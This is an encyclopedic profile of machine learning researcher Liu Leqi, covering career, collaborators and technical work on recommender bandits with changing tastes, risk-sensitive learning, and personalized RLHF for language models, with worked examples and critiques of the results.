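# Liu Leqi: career and research on human preferences and machine learning

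## Education, appointments and collaborators

Liu Leqi is a machine learning researcher and an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin. (Liu signs papers with the family name first; university pages use "Leqi Liu".) In machine learning, engineers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. They choose a family of possible models and an objective that scores each one, then search for the model with the best score. People generate and label the data, choose the objective, judge the result and live with the output. Liu studies what a learning system should assume about these people, especially the ones it serves, including whether their tastes change and how much they mind a small chance of a very bad outcome.

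In the doctoral thesis *Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2023), Liu argued that academic work on machine learning had mostly overlooked or oversimplified people. Theorists who included them tended to model them as rational or nearly rational, or as opponents and strategists. Liu thought this could produce systems that are useless because nobody had studied how people would use them, or that harm users by ignoring their preferences. Even a system the public never uses depends on the people who build it, so understanding their influence should make it more reliable.

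### Degrees, fellowship and internships

Liu holds bachelor's degrees in computer science from Bryn Mawr College and in mathematics from Haverford College, and spent the spring of 2016 at AIT-Budapest. Liu was in the class of 2017, according to Bryn Mawr's notice for a later talk, *'Human-Centered Machine Intelligence' with Leqi Liu '17*. In the thesis, Liu thanks four undergraduate advisers: Lynne Butler, Deepak Kumar, Jia Tao and Lyle Ungar.

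Ungar also co-authored the earliest paper Liu lists in *Publications*, a 2016 study of what Twitter profile pictures reveal about personality. The team estimated the personalities of more than 66,000 users from their tweets, then looked for features of their profile pictures that correlated with each trait, controlling for demographics. Agreeable and conscientious users showed more positive emotion in their pictures, while users high in openness chose more aesthetic photos. The reliability of these correlations depends on how accurate the tweet-based personality estimates were.

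Liu returned to this kind of inference in 2022, in a study of loneliness with Yueyi Jiang, Yunfan Jiang and Piotr Winkielman. Trained annotators labeled Reddit posts, and the researchers then fitted language models to the labels. The models separated lonely posts from others with more than 97% accuracy. Average accuracy fell to 77% when the models sorted the posts into finer categories of loneliness.

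Liu completed a PhD in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University in August 2023. The advisor was Zachary Lipton, a professor of machine learning and operations research who, according to the university, is also chief technology officer of Abridge, a clinical-notes software company. Lipton chaired the thesis committee, whose other members were Hoda Heidari, Fatma Kılınç-Karzan and Jon Kleinberg of Cornell. Funding came from an Air Force Research Laboratory award, contracts with Optum Technology and ZestFinance, and an Open Philanthropy fellowship.

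Liu held the Open Phil AI Fellowship from 2020 to 2023, and it is the clearest early link between Liu's research and AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose focus areas include potential risks from advanced AI, chose ten PhD students from more than 380 applicants for the 2020 class. It estimated that the whole class would cost about $2.3 million over five years.

Open Philanthropy wanted to support a small group of researchers who would make the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their work, and to build a community among them, with gatherings once or twice a year. Fellows had a broad mandate to decide for themselves which research would be most valuable.

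Open Philanthropy wrote that Liu aimed to develop learning systems that "can infer human preferences from their behaviors" and help people achieve their goals and well-being. It also noted Liu's interest in using social science theory in the design of algorithms. Others in the class did work closer to what most people would recognize as safety research. Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, was building tests of how well models align with human values, and Ethan Perez, then at New York University, was looking for ways to train systems to answer questions that people cannot.

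Liu interned twice during the doctorate, at Apple Siri in the summer of 2019 and at Google DeepMind in London in the summer of 2022. The DeepMind internship was on deep reinforcement learning for mechanism design. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a numerical reward. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules, such as those for an auction or a tax, will lead people with their own interests to a good collective result. Liu's DeepMind colleagues included Raphael Koster, Andrea Tacchetti and Christopher Summerfield, who later co-authored a study with Liu on how an AI system might divide a common resource.

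By February 2023, when Liu spoke at Stanford's Statistics Seminar, Liu's doctoral research had two parts. One drew on economics to build learning algorithms that respect people's attitudes to risk, which matter in fields such as healthcare and finance. The other drew on psychology to build recommender systems for users whose tastes change over time.

### Appointments since the doctorate

Liu was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton Language and Intelligence from 2023 to 2024. In 2024 Liu became an assistant professor at UT Austin's business school, McCombs, in the Department of Information, Risk, and Operations Management. The department's doctoral program covers decision science, information systems, operations management and statistics, with a focus on business applications, according to Texas McCombs' *IROM Ph.D*. Liu's research, which draws on economics and marketing to design algorithms,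 fits reasonably well there.

Liu's appointment is in "use-inspired AI", a label the department has also used for a postdoctoral job with Professor Maytal Saar-Tsechansky and for a PhD position. In the notice for the postdoctoral job, UT Austin described use-inspired AI as work on AI systems, and on ways for people and AI to collaborate, that reliably improves outcomes in health care and other high-impact settings.

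In 2025 Liu also became affiliated faculty in the university's computer science department and took a 20% appointment at Google as a visiting faculty researcher. In March 2026 Liu listed both roles as current, alongside the assistant professorship. Liu is also a core member of the university's Machine Learning Laboratory, according to UT Austin's *Leqi Liu*, and is building a group of students called the HUMAIN Lab, short for "human-centered machine intelligence". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are now the main subject of Liu's research, though they hardly figure in the papers from before 2024.

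### Collaborators and their problems

Lipton is Liu's most frequent co-author, on 12 of the 25 papers (excluding the thesis) that Liu lists up to 2024. Liu's other long-running collaborations each developed around a particular technical problem.

Liu Leqi's early theoretical work came from collaborating with Pradeep Ravikumar. Their first joint paper, written in 2018 with Chen Dan, Bryon Aragam and Eric Xing, was about learning from data that is mostly unlabeled. A program that must sort items into K classes can use the unlabeled items to find K clusters, then use labels only to work out which cluster belongs to which class. The team derived a bound on the number of labels needed that grows as K log K, without assuming any particular shape for the clusters. That is about how many random draws it takes to see each of K equally common classes at least once, so a few labels can be enough. The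 clusters must match the true classes reasonably well, and the team also measured the effect of a mismatch.

Liu's theoretical work began to include people in 2019, when Liu worked with Fan Yang, Lipton, Ravikumar and others on designing games that reveal a player's psychological traits. Researchers had usually built such games by intuition. The team instead searched for the game that maximized the mutual information between traits and behavior, which is how much watching someone play reduces uncertainty about their traits. This quantity is hard to compute exactly, so they maximized a lower bound on it. They modeled the traits using prospect theory, an account from behavioral economics of how people weigh gains, losses and odds. Their games distinguished players with different traits much better than hand-made ones did, though a player who does not fit prospect theory would be harder to assess.

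Ravikumar and Liu also questioned the standard objective of machine learning, the expected loss. A loss measures how bad a single prediction is, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The expected loss of a model f is its average loss over all the cases it might be given, written E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is the input, Y the true answer and ℓ the loss. In practice, engineers minimize the average loss over the data they have.

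In 2019, Liu, Ravikumar and Adarsh Prasad asked whether an objective closer to the way people judge risk would do better than expected loss, which doesn't reflect how errors are spread across groups. For example, a model that errs on 5% of cases in every group of people has an expected loss of 0.05, and so does a model that errs on half the cases in a group making up a tenth of the population and never errs elsewhere. In 2020, the three worked with Justin Khim on the statistical theory for a wider family of such objectives.

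Between 2020 and 2022, Liu wrote five papers with Kamyar Azizzadenesheli, Audrey Huang and Lipton on risk functionals, which are rules that turn a whole distribution of losses or rewards into one number. Lipton was Liu's advisor, and Liu's thesis lists Azizzadenesheli among its mentors. A common way to train a decision-making system is to improve its policy in small steps until no small step helps. In some settings, this finds the best policy for average reward. The group showed that for one widely used risk-averse objective, the same method can stop at a policy well short of the best, and they found examples easy to construct.

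Two other papers with this group were about evaluating untried policies. A hospital or a website, for example, may have records of past decisions and want to know how a different policy would have done. Liu and the others first estimated the full distribution of outcomes under the new policy, then used that one estimate to calculate any number of risk measures. For one-off decisions, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times the data. Long sequences of decisions are harder because the usual method reweights each record by how likely the new policy was to make the same choices, and over many steps those weights become extremely small or large. The second paper reduced this problem by adding a model of the environment.

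Liu and Lipton worked on recommendation with Fatma Kılınç-Karzan, who also sat on Liu's thesis committee, and Alan Montgomery. Their two papers together, from 2021 and 2023, start from the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. A system repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", and learns only from the reward of the option it picked. It has to balance trying uncertain options against repeating the one that has given the best rewards so far. In a recommender system, the arms might be genres and the reward a user's rating. The classical version assumes that each arm's rewards come from a distribution that never changes, so a user never tires of anything. Liu and Lipton also worked with Omer Ben-Porat, Lee Cohen and Yishay Mansour on a related problem in which dissatisfied users may leave for good.

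Heidari, another member of the committee, worked with Liu, Charvi Rastogi and Kenneth Holstein on when a person and a machine decide better together than either does alone. Experiments had given mixed results, and researchers rarely explained where the improvement was supposed to come from. The four classified the ways human and machine decisions can differ, then used a mathematical rule for combining them to explore when the combination should outperform both. They used synthetic data, so their work can show under which conditions combining decisions would help, but not how often those conditions occur in real workplaces.

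When Liu turned to language models, Lipton remained a collaborator and Xinyu Li joined them. The three developed a personalized form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, usually by picking the better of two. A second model learns to predict those judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the language model. Engineers began using people's judgments because it is hard to specify in advance what makes text good. The standard method treats all the judgments as if they reflected one set of preferences, and Liu, Li and Lipton objected that this goes wrong when the people giving the feedback want different things.

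## Doctoral research on changing tastes and attitudes to risk

In the thesis, Liu proposed designing a learning system in three steps: decide whose characteristics matter for the task and which ones, model those characteristics reliably, and build the model into the algorithm. Ideally the model is simple, and it can be a short equation. Liu expected researchers in human-computer interaction to help by running user studies to find the right characteristics and test the models. Liu also expected psychology and behavioral economics to supply assumptions, which are most useful when data are scarce.

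Liu applied the steps to users' changing tastes in recommender systems and to decision-makers' attitudes to risk in decision-support systems. Liu's HUMAIN Lab still refers readers to the thesis for this framework.

### Rebounding bandits

People tend to enjoy a song less each time they hear it in a row, and to enjoy it again after a break. Psychologists call the decline satiation. The classical bandit model, in which tastes never change, has no room for it. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, gave each arm a satiation level that rises when the system picks the arm and decays when it doesn't. (The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2021.)

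Write s_t for an arm's satiation at step t, and let u_t be 1 if the system picks the arm at that step and 0 if not. Satiation starts at zero, and after the first pick it follows

s_t = γ(s_{t−1} + u_{t−1}) + noise

Picking the arm at step t then gives

reward = b − λs_t

Here b is the base reward, λ is how strongly satiation reduces enjoyment, and γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, is the share of satiation that remains after each step.

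With b = 1, λ = 1, γ = 0.5 and no noise, the first pick gives a reward of 1. Satiation is then 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5, so a second pick in a row gives 0.5. Satiation then rises to 0.5 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75, so a third gives 0.25, and every further pick halves the reward again. If the system rests the arm after the third pick, the next reward recovers to about 0.56 after one step of rest, or about 0.78 after two.

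The greedy strategy always picks the arm with the highest immediate reward. It can fail here because each pick lowers that arm's later rewards. Suppose there are three picks and two arms, with base rewards of 1.75 and 1, and that λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 for both. The greedy strategy picks the better arm twice, for 1.75 and 1.25, and then gets 1 from either arm, for a total of 4. Picking the weaker arm second gives 1.75, 1 and 1.5, for a total of 4.25, because the better arm has had time to recover.

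Liu and colleagues proved that the greedy policy is optimal when there is no noise and all arms have the same b, λ and γ. The policy then cycles through the arms, which doesn't require knowing the three values. They connected this with an old marketing finding that consumers switch brands even after researchers control for price and promotion. But in most real catalogs the values differ, because people like some genres more than others and tire of them at different speeds.

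When the arms differ, the system has to plan, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Liu and colleagues therefore planned in shorter windows. In a simulation with five arms, finding the best sequence of 30 picks took 1,610 seconds. Using windows of up to 15 steps took under two seconds and gave a similar total reward.

All of this assumes that the system knows how quickly the user tires. When it doesn't, it can use the team's algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan:

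1. Explore: pick each arm many times in a row. The first pick shows the base reward, and the drop from it at each later pick shows the effect of satiation.
2. Estimate: fit a straight line that predicts each drop from the one before. The slope is γ and the intercept is λγ. In the example above the drops are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and so on, and each is half the previous one plus 0.5, so γ = 0.5 and λ = 1.
3. Plan: use the estimates to choose the next window of picks, and repeat.

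The team measured the algorithm by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a benchmark that uses the true values. With K arms and T steps, regret grows no faster than √K × T^(2/3) × log T, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero as T grows. In simulations of 60 to 400 steps, regret grew at close to the predicted T^(2/3) rate.

This is a good result for the model, but the exploration would be hard on a real user. With 1,000 recommendations to make and five genres, the algorithm would spend about the first 100 showing each genre 20 times in a row. The regret measure also leaves out boredom the algorithm caused in earlier planning windows, because the benchmark starts each window with the user as tired as the algorithm has left them. The method takes the base reward from a single rating, which in practice would be noisy.

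Liu and colleagues named some limits of their model. It assumes that satiation with one arm has no effect on the others, so a diner who is tired of one pizzeria would enjoy another as much as before. It also leaves out tastes that grow with exposure, such as brand loyalty.

### Departing bandits

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) covers users who can leave, unlike the rebounding model, in which even a bored user stays for all T steps. Users arrive one after another, each with a hidden type that determines how likely they are to click on each category. A user who doesn't click may leave for good, so the system can lose all of that user's future clicks by trying an uncertain recommendation.

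If all users are of one type, the best policy always recommends the category with the highest ratio of click probability to the probability of leaving. With two types, the system can learn about a user's type from their clicks. In the team's example, 40% of users are type x, who click on 50% of category 1 recommendations and 40% of category 2 recommendations. The rest are type y, who click on 28% and 39% respectively. Everyone leaves at the first recommendation they don't click. Category 2 is the better first recommendation, with a 39.4% chance of a click against 36.8% for category 1. Each click on category 2 makes it slightly more likely that the user is type x, so the best policy switches to category 1 after seven rounds.

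The team proved that with two user types, two categories and users who leave after the first missed click, some policy with at most one switch is always optimal. That leaves few enough policies for a system to treat each as an arm and learn which is best. Regret over T users is then of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor, so a hundred times as many users means only about ten times the loss. A system that never switches loses a fixed amount on every user. In the example, always recommending category 2 loses only about 0.00001 clicks per user, so switching can be optimal, but the example doesn't show that it matters much in practice. The team left open what happens with more categories, or when users only sometimes leave after a missed click.

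### A field test with comics readers

Neither model came with evidence that people's tastes shift during a session with a recommender. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for such evidence on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 comic strips in under half an hour and rated each from 1 to 9. The strips came from five series, which served as the arms: a family comic, an office comic, a gag comic, and one conservative and one liberal political cartoon. The researchers chose comics because they are quick to read and few people have strong prior feelings about them. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed the attention checks, which included questions such as how many characters were in a strip.

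The main test used two of the seven groups. One group of 40 cycled through the five genres ten times. Another group of 38 read ten strips of one genre, then ten of the next, and so on. Both groups saw the same strips, so if tastes were fixed, each genre's average rating should have been about the same in both. The researchers used a permutation test to judge whether a gap was larger than chance would produce. They shuffled participants between the groups 10,000 times and looked at how often a gap that large appeared.

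The table gives the average rating in the cycling group minus the average in the block group.

| Genre | All readers | Daily comics readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | 0.573 | −0.664 | 1.475 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.445 | −0.694 | 1.274 |
| Family | 0.290 | −0.394 | 0.784 |
| Gag | 0.132 | −0.556 | 0.635 |
| Office | 0.047 | −0.647 | 0.552 |

Across all readers, the gaps for the two political genres and the family comic were statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues concluded that preferences were not fixed, even over half an hour. They allowed a 10% chance of any false positive across the five tests. At the more usual 5%, only the two political results would have been significant.

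The split by reading habits is more surprising. Less frequent readers preferred variety in every genre, as the satiation model predicts, while daily readers gave higher ratings to blocks of the same genre. But the subgroups are small, with 16 or 17 daily readers in each condition, and different people rated the two sequences. If one group included more generous raters by chance, ratings for all five genres would shift in the same direction, as they did for both kinds of reader. For less frequent readers, the gap also widened during the session, which generous raters alone wouldn't explain. The result for daily readers is weaker because their gap stayed roughly constant.

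It is also unclear how much of the effect is satiation. In the block sequence each genre appears at only one stage of the session, so general boredom with reading 50 comics would lower the ratings of the genres shown late. Such boredom would still break the assumption of fixed rewards, but an algorithm couldn't relieve it by switching genres. Liu and colleagues tested only whether ratings depended on the order of the comics, and did not fit the rebounding equations to the ratings.

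The other groups either chose their own genres or received recommendations from standard bandit algorithms. People who chose for themselves gave slightly lower total ratings than those using one common algorithm (319 points against 324), but more of them said the comics had captured their preferences well (81% against 75%). Both differences could be due to chance. Only the block sequence, at 63%, did significantly worse than free choice. The researchers presented this part as exploratory and suggested judging recommenders by more than total ratings.

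A short paid study is weak evidence about how tastes develop on a real platform over months, or about music and news, where people arrive with strong preferences. Participants had to finish to get their $7.50, so the study also couldn't be used to measure the departures that Ben-Porat and colleagues had modeled. Commercial recommenders draw on other users' histories too, whereas the algorithms here learned about each reader from scratch. The study does provide a public dataset of complete sequences of recommendations and ratings, along with software for running similar tests, which academics without access to a large platform had mostly lacked.

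### Attitudes to risk

Suppose a model makes five predictions with losses of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, while a second model loses 2.5 every time. The first has the lower average loss, 2 against 2.5, but anyone who can't tolerate a loss of 10 would choose the second. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a risk functional that reflects this preference by averaging the losses over some worst share of cases. Over the worst fifth, the first model averages 10 and the second 2.5.

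CVaR can also protect a minority whose members the data don't identify, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals*. If the minority makes up a fifth of the population, its average loss can't be higher than the average loss of the worst-off fifth, so lowering that average limits the harm to the minority.

The earlier paper *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* (Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar, 2019) takes its risk functional from cumulative prospect theory. According to this theory, people give rare, extreme outcomes more weight than their probability justifies. In the paper's example, one model loses 100 with probability 0.05 and another always loses 5.01. The first has the lower average loss, 5, but most people would choose the second to avoid the large loss.

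To reproduce this, the team passed the cumulative probability p, the share of losses at or below a given level, through a weighting function w. With the settings they used on real data, it is

w(p) = p + 2.8(p³ − 1.5p² + 0.5p)

In the example, the first model has no loss with probability 0.95, and w(0.95) is about 0.89. The remaining 5% chance of losing 100 therefore counts as 11%, and the model's risk rises from 5 to about 11, well above 5.01. For the losses of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the same function gives a risk of about 3.3, between the average of 2 and the worst-fifth figure of 10.

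During training, the method ranks the examples by loss and weights each one by the slope of w at its rank. The middle example gets a weight of 0.3, and those with the highest and lowest losses get 2.4. The lowest losses are often so small that their weight makes little difference.

The team expected the method to avoid very bad results for any one group, and tested this in three experiments. In the first, on synthetic data, 5% of cases followed a different rule from the rest. The method produced smaller errors on this minority than ordinary training did, but larger errors on the majority. CVaR, when set to focus on a small share of the worst cases, reduced the minority's errors further but increased the majority's errors more.

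The second experiment was on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. The new method made more errors overall than ordinary training, but its error rates were more similar across demographic groups.

In the third, a neural network classified faces by gender, and the team compared results for white people and everyone else. One measure was the ratio of the two groups' rates of favorable predictions, where 1 means equal rates. It rose from 0.837 to 0.848, while accuracy fell from 87.7% to 87.5%. The ratio had a standard deviation of about 0.04 across ten training runs, so the increase is weak evidence of an effect on fairness.

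According to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* (2019), several reviewers found it unclear why the method should improve fairness. The most likely reason it would is that a group the model handles badly will have many of the largest losses. But when a group's errors are frequent and moderate, they fall in the middle of the ranking, and the method gives them less weight than ordinary training would. The second of Liu's three steps also has a gap, because the team chose the curve to match published estimates of how people typically weigh probabilities and didn't measure the attitudes of anyone who would use these models. A judge or a doctor might not want a model to copy the typical person's view of small risks.

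### Many risk measures from one estimate

Decision-makers differ in their attitudes to risk, so it helps to have guarantees that don't depend on choosing one measure in advance. Liu and colleagues aimed to provide such guarantees in their 2022 work on general risk functionals. They estimated the whole distribution of a model's losses by calculating, for every level r, the share of examples with a loss of at most r. They then considered risk functionals that always assign similar risks to similar distributions. CVaR, the average and the prospect-theory measure all qualify when losses are bounded. An accurate estimate of the distribution therefore gives accurate estimates of all these risks at once.

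The harder part is that training searches through many models. The one that looks best on the data may just have been lucky, so the guarantee has to cover every candidate at the same time. Earlier results did this for particular families of risk measures, or covered many measures for a single model. Liu and colleagues proved a bound for both together. With n examples and a finite set of M models, the error in the estimated share is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

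2√(log(4M)/2n) + √(log(1/δ)/2n)

for every model and every level of loss. With 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 5 percentage points.

For infinite sets of models, the team replaced M with the number of orderings needed to sort the examples by loss under every model. This can be much smaller than the number of different results the models can produce. For instance, if a model can get each of three examples right or wrong, there are eight possible patterns of loss, but four orderings are enough to sort them all.

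The guarantee is weaker for measures that depend on rare cases. If losses lie between 0 and 1, an error of 5 percentage points in the estimated distribution shifts the average loss by at most 0.05, but it can shift the average of the worst fifth of losses by up to 0.25. A very risk-averse user therefore needs far more data for the same precision.

The team also extended the 2019 training method to a broader class of risks, still weighting examples by their rank, and proved that it converges. Liu and others later released RiskyZoo, a software library for comparing such methods.

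Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, had already used the same idea on logged decisions. The records come from an old policy, so simple counting would give the wrong distribution for a new one. One of their estimators corrects for this by reweighting. If a hospital gave a certain kind of patient a treatment one time in five, and the new policy would always give it, each of those treated patients counts five times. Choices that were rarer under the old policy get larger weights, so the estimate is least reliable where the new policy departs most from past practice.

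The thesis also includes a measure that gives extremes less weight instead of more. With Edward Kennedy, Liu studied rules for treating a patient when the median outcome for similar patients is better with treatment than without, so that a few unusual patients don't decide what happens to the rest. Suppose five similar patients would each score 5 untreated, and that with treatment four would score 4 and one would score 20. The mean rises to 7.2, but the median falls to 4, so the median rule withholds a treatment that would make four of the five worse off. Now suppose that with treatment four would score 6 and the fifth would score 0. Under the median rule all five would be treated, because the median rises to 6 regardless of the fifth patient's score. Under a rule based on the worst fifth of outcomes, they would not be treated, because the lowest score falls from 5 to 0.

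## Training language models on feedback

Liu's 2019 method used the same curve to represent everyone's attitude to risk. Standard RLHF is based on a similar assumption, that everyone has the same preferences. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analyzed the effects of this assumption when people disagree. They proposed personalized RLHF (P-RLHF), which learns a small model of each user along with the language model. Liu and Xinyu Li contributed equally to the paper.

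### How a shared reward becomes a majority vote

A reward model gives every answer a score, r. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Nothing in this formula depends on who the person is. Suppose 70% of people prefer the long answer to some question and 30% prefer the short one. Training then looks for the gap d that minimizes

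−0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d)

The minimum is at σ(d) = 0.7, where the gap d is about 0.85. So the reward model predicts that every user has a 0.7 chance of preferring the long answer. If each person's preference is firm, the prediction is off by 0.3 for the majority and by 0.7 for the minority. With a 90% majority, the minority's error would be 0.9.

The next stage of RLHF makes this worse. It trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal solution, the odds of the long answer over the short one grow by a factor of e^(d/β), where d is the gap between their rewards. Li and colleagues used β = 0.1 in two of their experiments. With that value, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds by almost 5,000, so when 70% of people prefer the long answer and 30% the short one, the model gives the long answer to practically all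 of them.

This does little harm where people mostly agree, for example that they want accurate answers. It matters for things like length, tone and level of detail, where preferences differ.

### The user embedding

P-RLHF places a user embedding before the prompt. The embedding has the same numerical format as the model's input words, so the model processes it like a few extra words, though it needn't match any real ones. One part comes from any available text about the user, such as age or stated preferences. The other part is tied to the user's identifier, such as an account number, and the model learns it from that user's choices.

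Li and colleagues tried two ways of learning the identifier part. In the individual version, each user's embedding is a generic embedding shared by everyone plus a personal offset. In the cluster version, it is a weighted mix of K shared embeddings. With 1,500 users and K = 10, the cluster version learns ten shared embeddings, plus ten weights for each user, instead of 1,500 offsets. For new users, the model uses the generic embedding and any text they provide.

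For training, the team adapted Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO compares each answer's probability under the model with its probability under the starting model:

m = β [log(new/old probability of preferred answer) − log(new/old probability of rejected answer)]

The loss is −log σ(m). With β = 0.5, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected one's gives m ≈ 0.69, so σ(m) is two thirds. Increasing m further lowers the loss.

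P-RLHF calculates m twice for each pair, once with the user's own identifier and once with the generic one, and mixes the results:

loss = −α log σ(m_user) − (1 − α) log σ(m_generic)

The team set α to 0.5. At α = 1, which drops the generic term, accuracy on known users was slightly higher, but accuracy on new users varied widely during training.

### Three tests of P-RLHF

Li and colleagues started with a case where they could work out the ideal behavior in advance. They took the ten most active annotators from a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their real choices with simulated ones. Seven always preferred the longer of two summaries, and three always preferred the shorter. The model got only identifiers and choices, with no description of the annotators' tastes.

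The three minority annotators always preferred the shorter summary, so the model produced empty summaries for them, the shortest possible, although the training data contained none. It wrote long summaries for the other seven annotators. The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of summaries as the annotator would.

| Annotators | Ordinary DPO | P-RLHF, individual version |
|---|---|---|
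| Seven who prefer longer | 75% | 89% |
| Three who prefer shorter | 25% | 94% |
| New annotators | 55% | 55% |

The method can learn opposite preferences from choices alone. It can also take a preference to a useless extreme, such as a blank summary for someone who likes short ones. The cluster version needed more clusters than there were kinds of annotator. There were two kinds, but it reached only 51% on the minority with two clusters, compared with 95% with five.

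The next test used six simulated users, in three pairs with opposite preferences. In the first pair, one user wanted answers a schoolchild could follow and the other wanted answers only a PhD student could follow. The second pair differed on whether answers should be concise or thorough, and the third on whether they should be friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 had supplied the preferences in the training data and also judged the results, on 50 new instructions. P-RLHF won about 91% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and 70% of comparisons with a model whose prompt stated the user's preference.

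That 70% is less impressive than it sounds because the model with the stated preference had no preference training. A fairer comparison would have used a model with both. Each simulated user also supplied more than 8,000 comparisons, far more than a real person would. Results varied by user. P-RLHF won every comparison with ordinary DPO for the users who wanted concise or unfriendly answers, but 63% for the one who wanted thorough answers.

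The most realistic test used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and various language models. The training set had 6,431 comparisons, only a few per person. Both P-RLHF and ordinary DPO had access to what people had written about themselves, so any advantage for P-RLHF had to come from the learned identifiers. GPT-4o role-played each user and judged 76 samples from 20 people, half of whom were new to the model. The versions of P-RLHF beat ordinary DPO on 62% to 66% of the samples.

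But Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two evenly matched models would both score above 50% if any comparisons were tied. With 30% ties, each would score 65%. The sample is also too small to rank the versions of P-RLHF. The best cluster version won 50 of the 76 samples and the individual version 49.

A version that used identifiers but no text won just 51% on the same 20 people, unsurprisingly, since it had only the generic embedding for the ten new people. On a larger sample of 70 people and 256 conversation turns, it won 65%. This is better evidence that the identifiers carry useful information, though the same rule about ties probably applies.

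When GPT-4o judged answers by imitating the people in PRISM, P-RLHF's answers beat the ones those people had chosen, with win rates of about 61%. Some of the chosen answers came from much stronger models than the 8-billion-parameter one that Li and colleagues trained. The result could mean that personalization works very well, or that GPT-4o is a poor substitute for human judges.

Later evidence makes the second explanation more plausible. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people compare generic answers with personalized ones from five recent models. (This is Jiarui Liu, not Liu Leqi.) People rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic versions. Model judges gave higher scores than people did, and even the best judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.37 with human ratings. The study weakens any result that relies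 on model judges, but it doesn't show that P-RLHF fails, because the annotators were judging on behalf of other users and the models used written facts about users instead of learned embeddings.

### Later personalization methods

Much of the work since then has been on learning a new user's tastes from a few examples. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer with several shared reward functions and gives each user a set of weights over them, somewhat like P-RLHF's clusters. Only the weights need to be fitted for a new user. With about four examples per person from PRISM, LoRe predicted which of two answers people had chosen 71% of the time, for both known and new users. A single shared reward function was right 64% of the time for known users and 61% for new ones.

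LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, also used the Reddit summaries but kept the annotators' real choices. Personalization raised accuracy from 63.7% to 66.5%, compared with a rise from 55% to 93% in P-RLHF's simulation with 40 annotators from the same dataset. The smaller gain may be partly because LoRe had far fewer comparisons per person, and partly because real annotators differ in less regular ways than simulated ones who care only about length.

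It is hard to say whether the newer methods are better than P-RLHF, because their developers have mostly compared them with other baselines. Bose and colleagues discussed P-RLHF but tested LoRe against two other personalized reward models, VPL and PAL. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also used VPL and PAL as its personalized baselines. After five responses from a new user, its method won 77% of comparisons with non-personalized answers. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also included VPL as a baseline. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) used DPO, DICE and CoPE as its preference-based baselines.

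*PRISM-X* (2026) directly uses P-RLHF's user embedding and personalized loss. Its researchers also trained a second model with ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled feedback.

P-RLHF also doesn't account for changes in taste, which Liu had studied earlier in the field test with comics readers. Its embeddings stay fixed once training ends. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) count it among the methods that need a lot of data in advance and a single round of training. Their own agent keeps written notes on each user, asks when it has no relevant note, and revises the notes when the user corrects it. In simulated household tasks with simulated users, it succeeded about 70% of the time after the users' tastes had changed. A version that could ask questions but not take corrections succeeded 36% of the time, because it treated outdated notes as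 reliable and stopped asking.

### Gradient entanglement

One weakness of DPO is that its loss can fall even when both the preferred and rejected answers become less likely, because the loss depends on the gap between them. For example, if the preferred answer's probability drops from 10% to 9% and the rejected answer's drops from 10% to 5%, the gap widens and the loss falls. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024), by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues including Liu, explains when this happens.

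Let g_w be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, meaning the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise it fastest. Let g_l be the same for the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the parameters by C(g_w − g_l), where C is a small positive number. For a small step, the change in each log-probability is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the step:

change for preferred answer ≈ C(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

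change for rejected answer ≈ C(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

The inner product g_w·g_l measures how much raising the probability of one answer also raises the probability of the other. The preferred answer's probability rises and the rejected answer's falls only if this inner product is smaller than the squared norms of both g_w and g_l.

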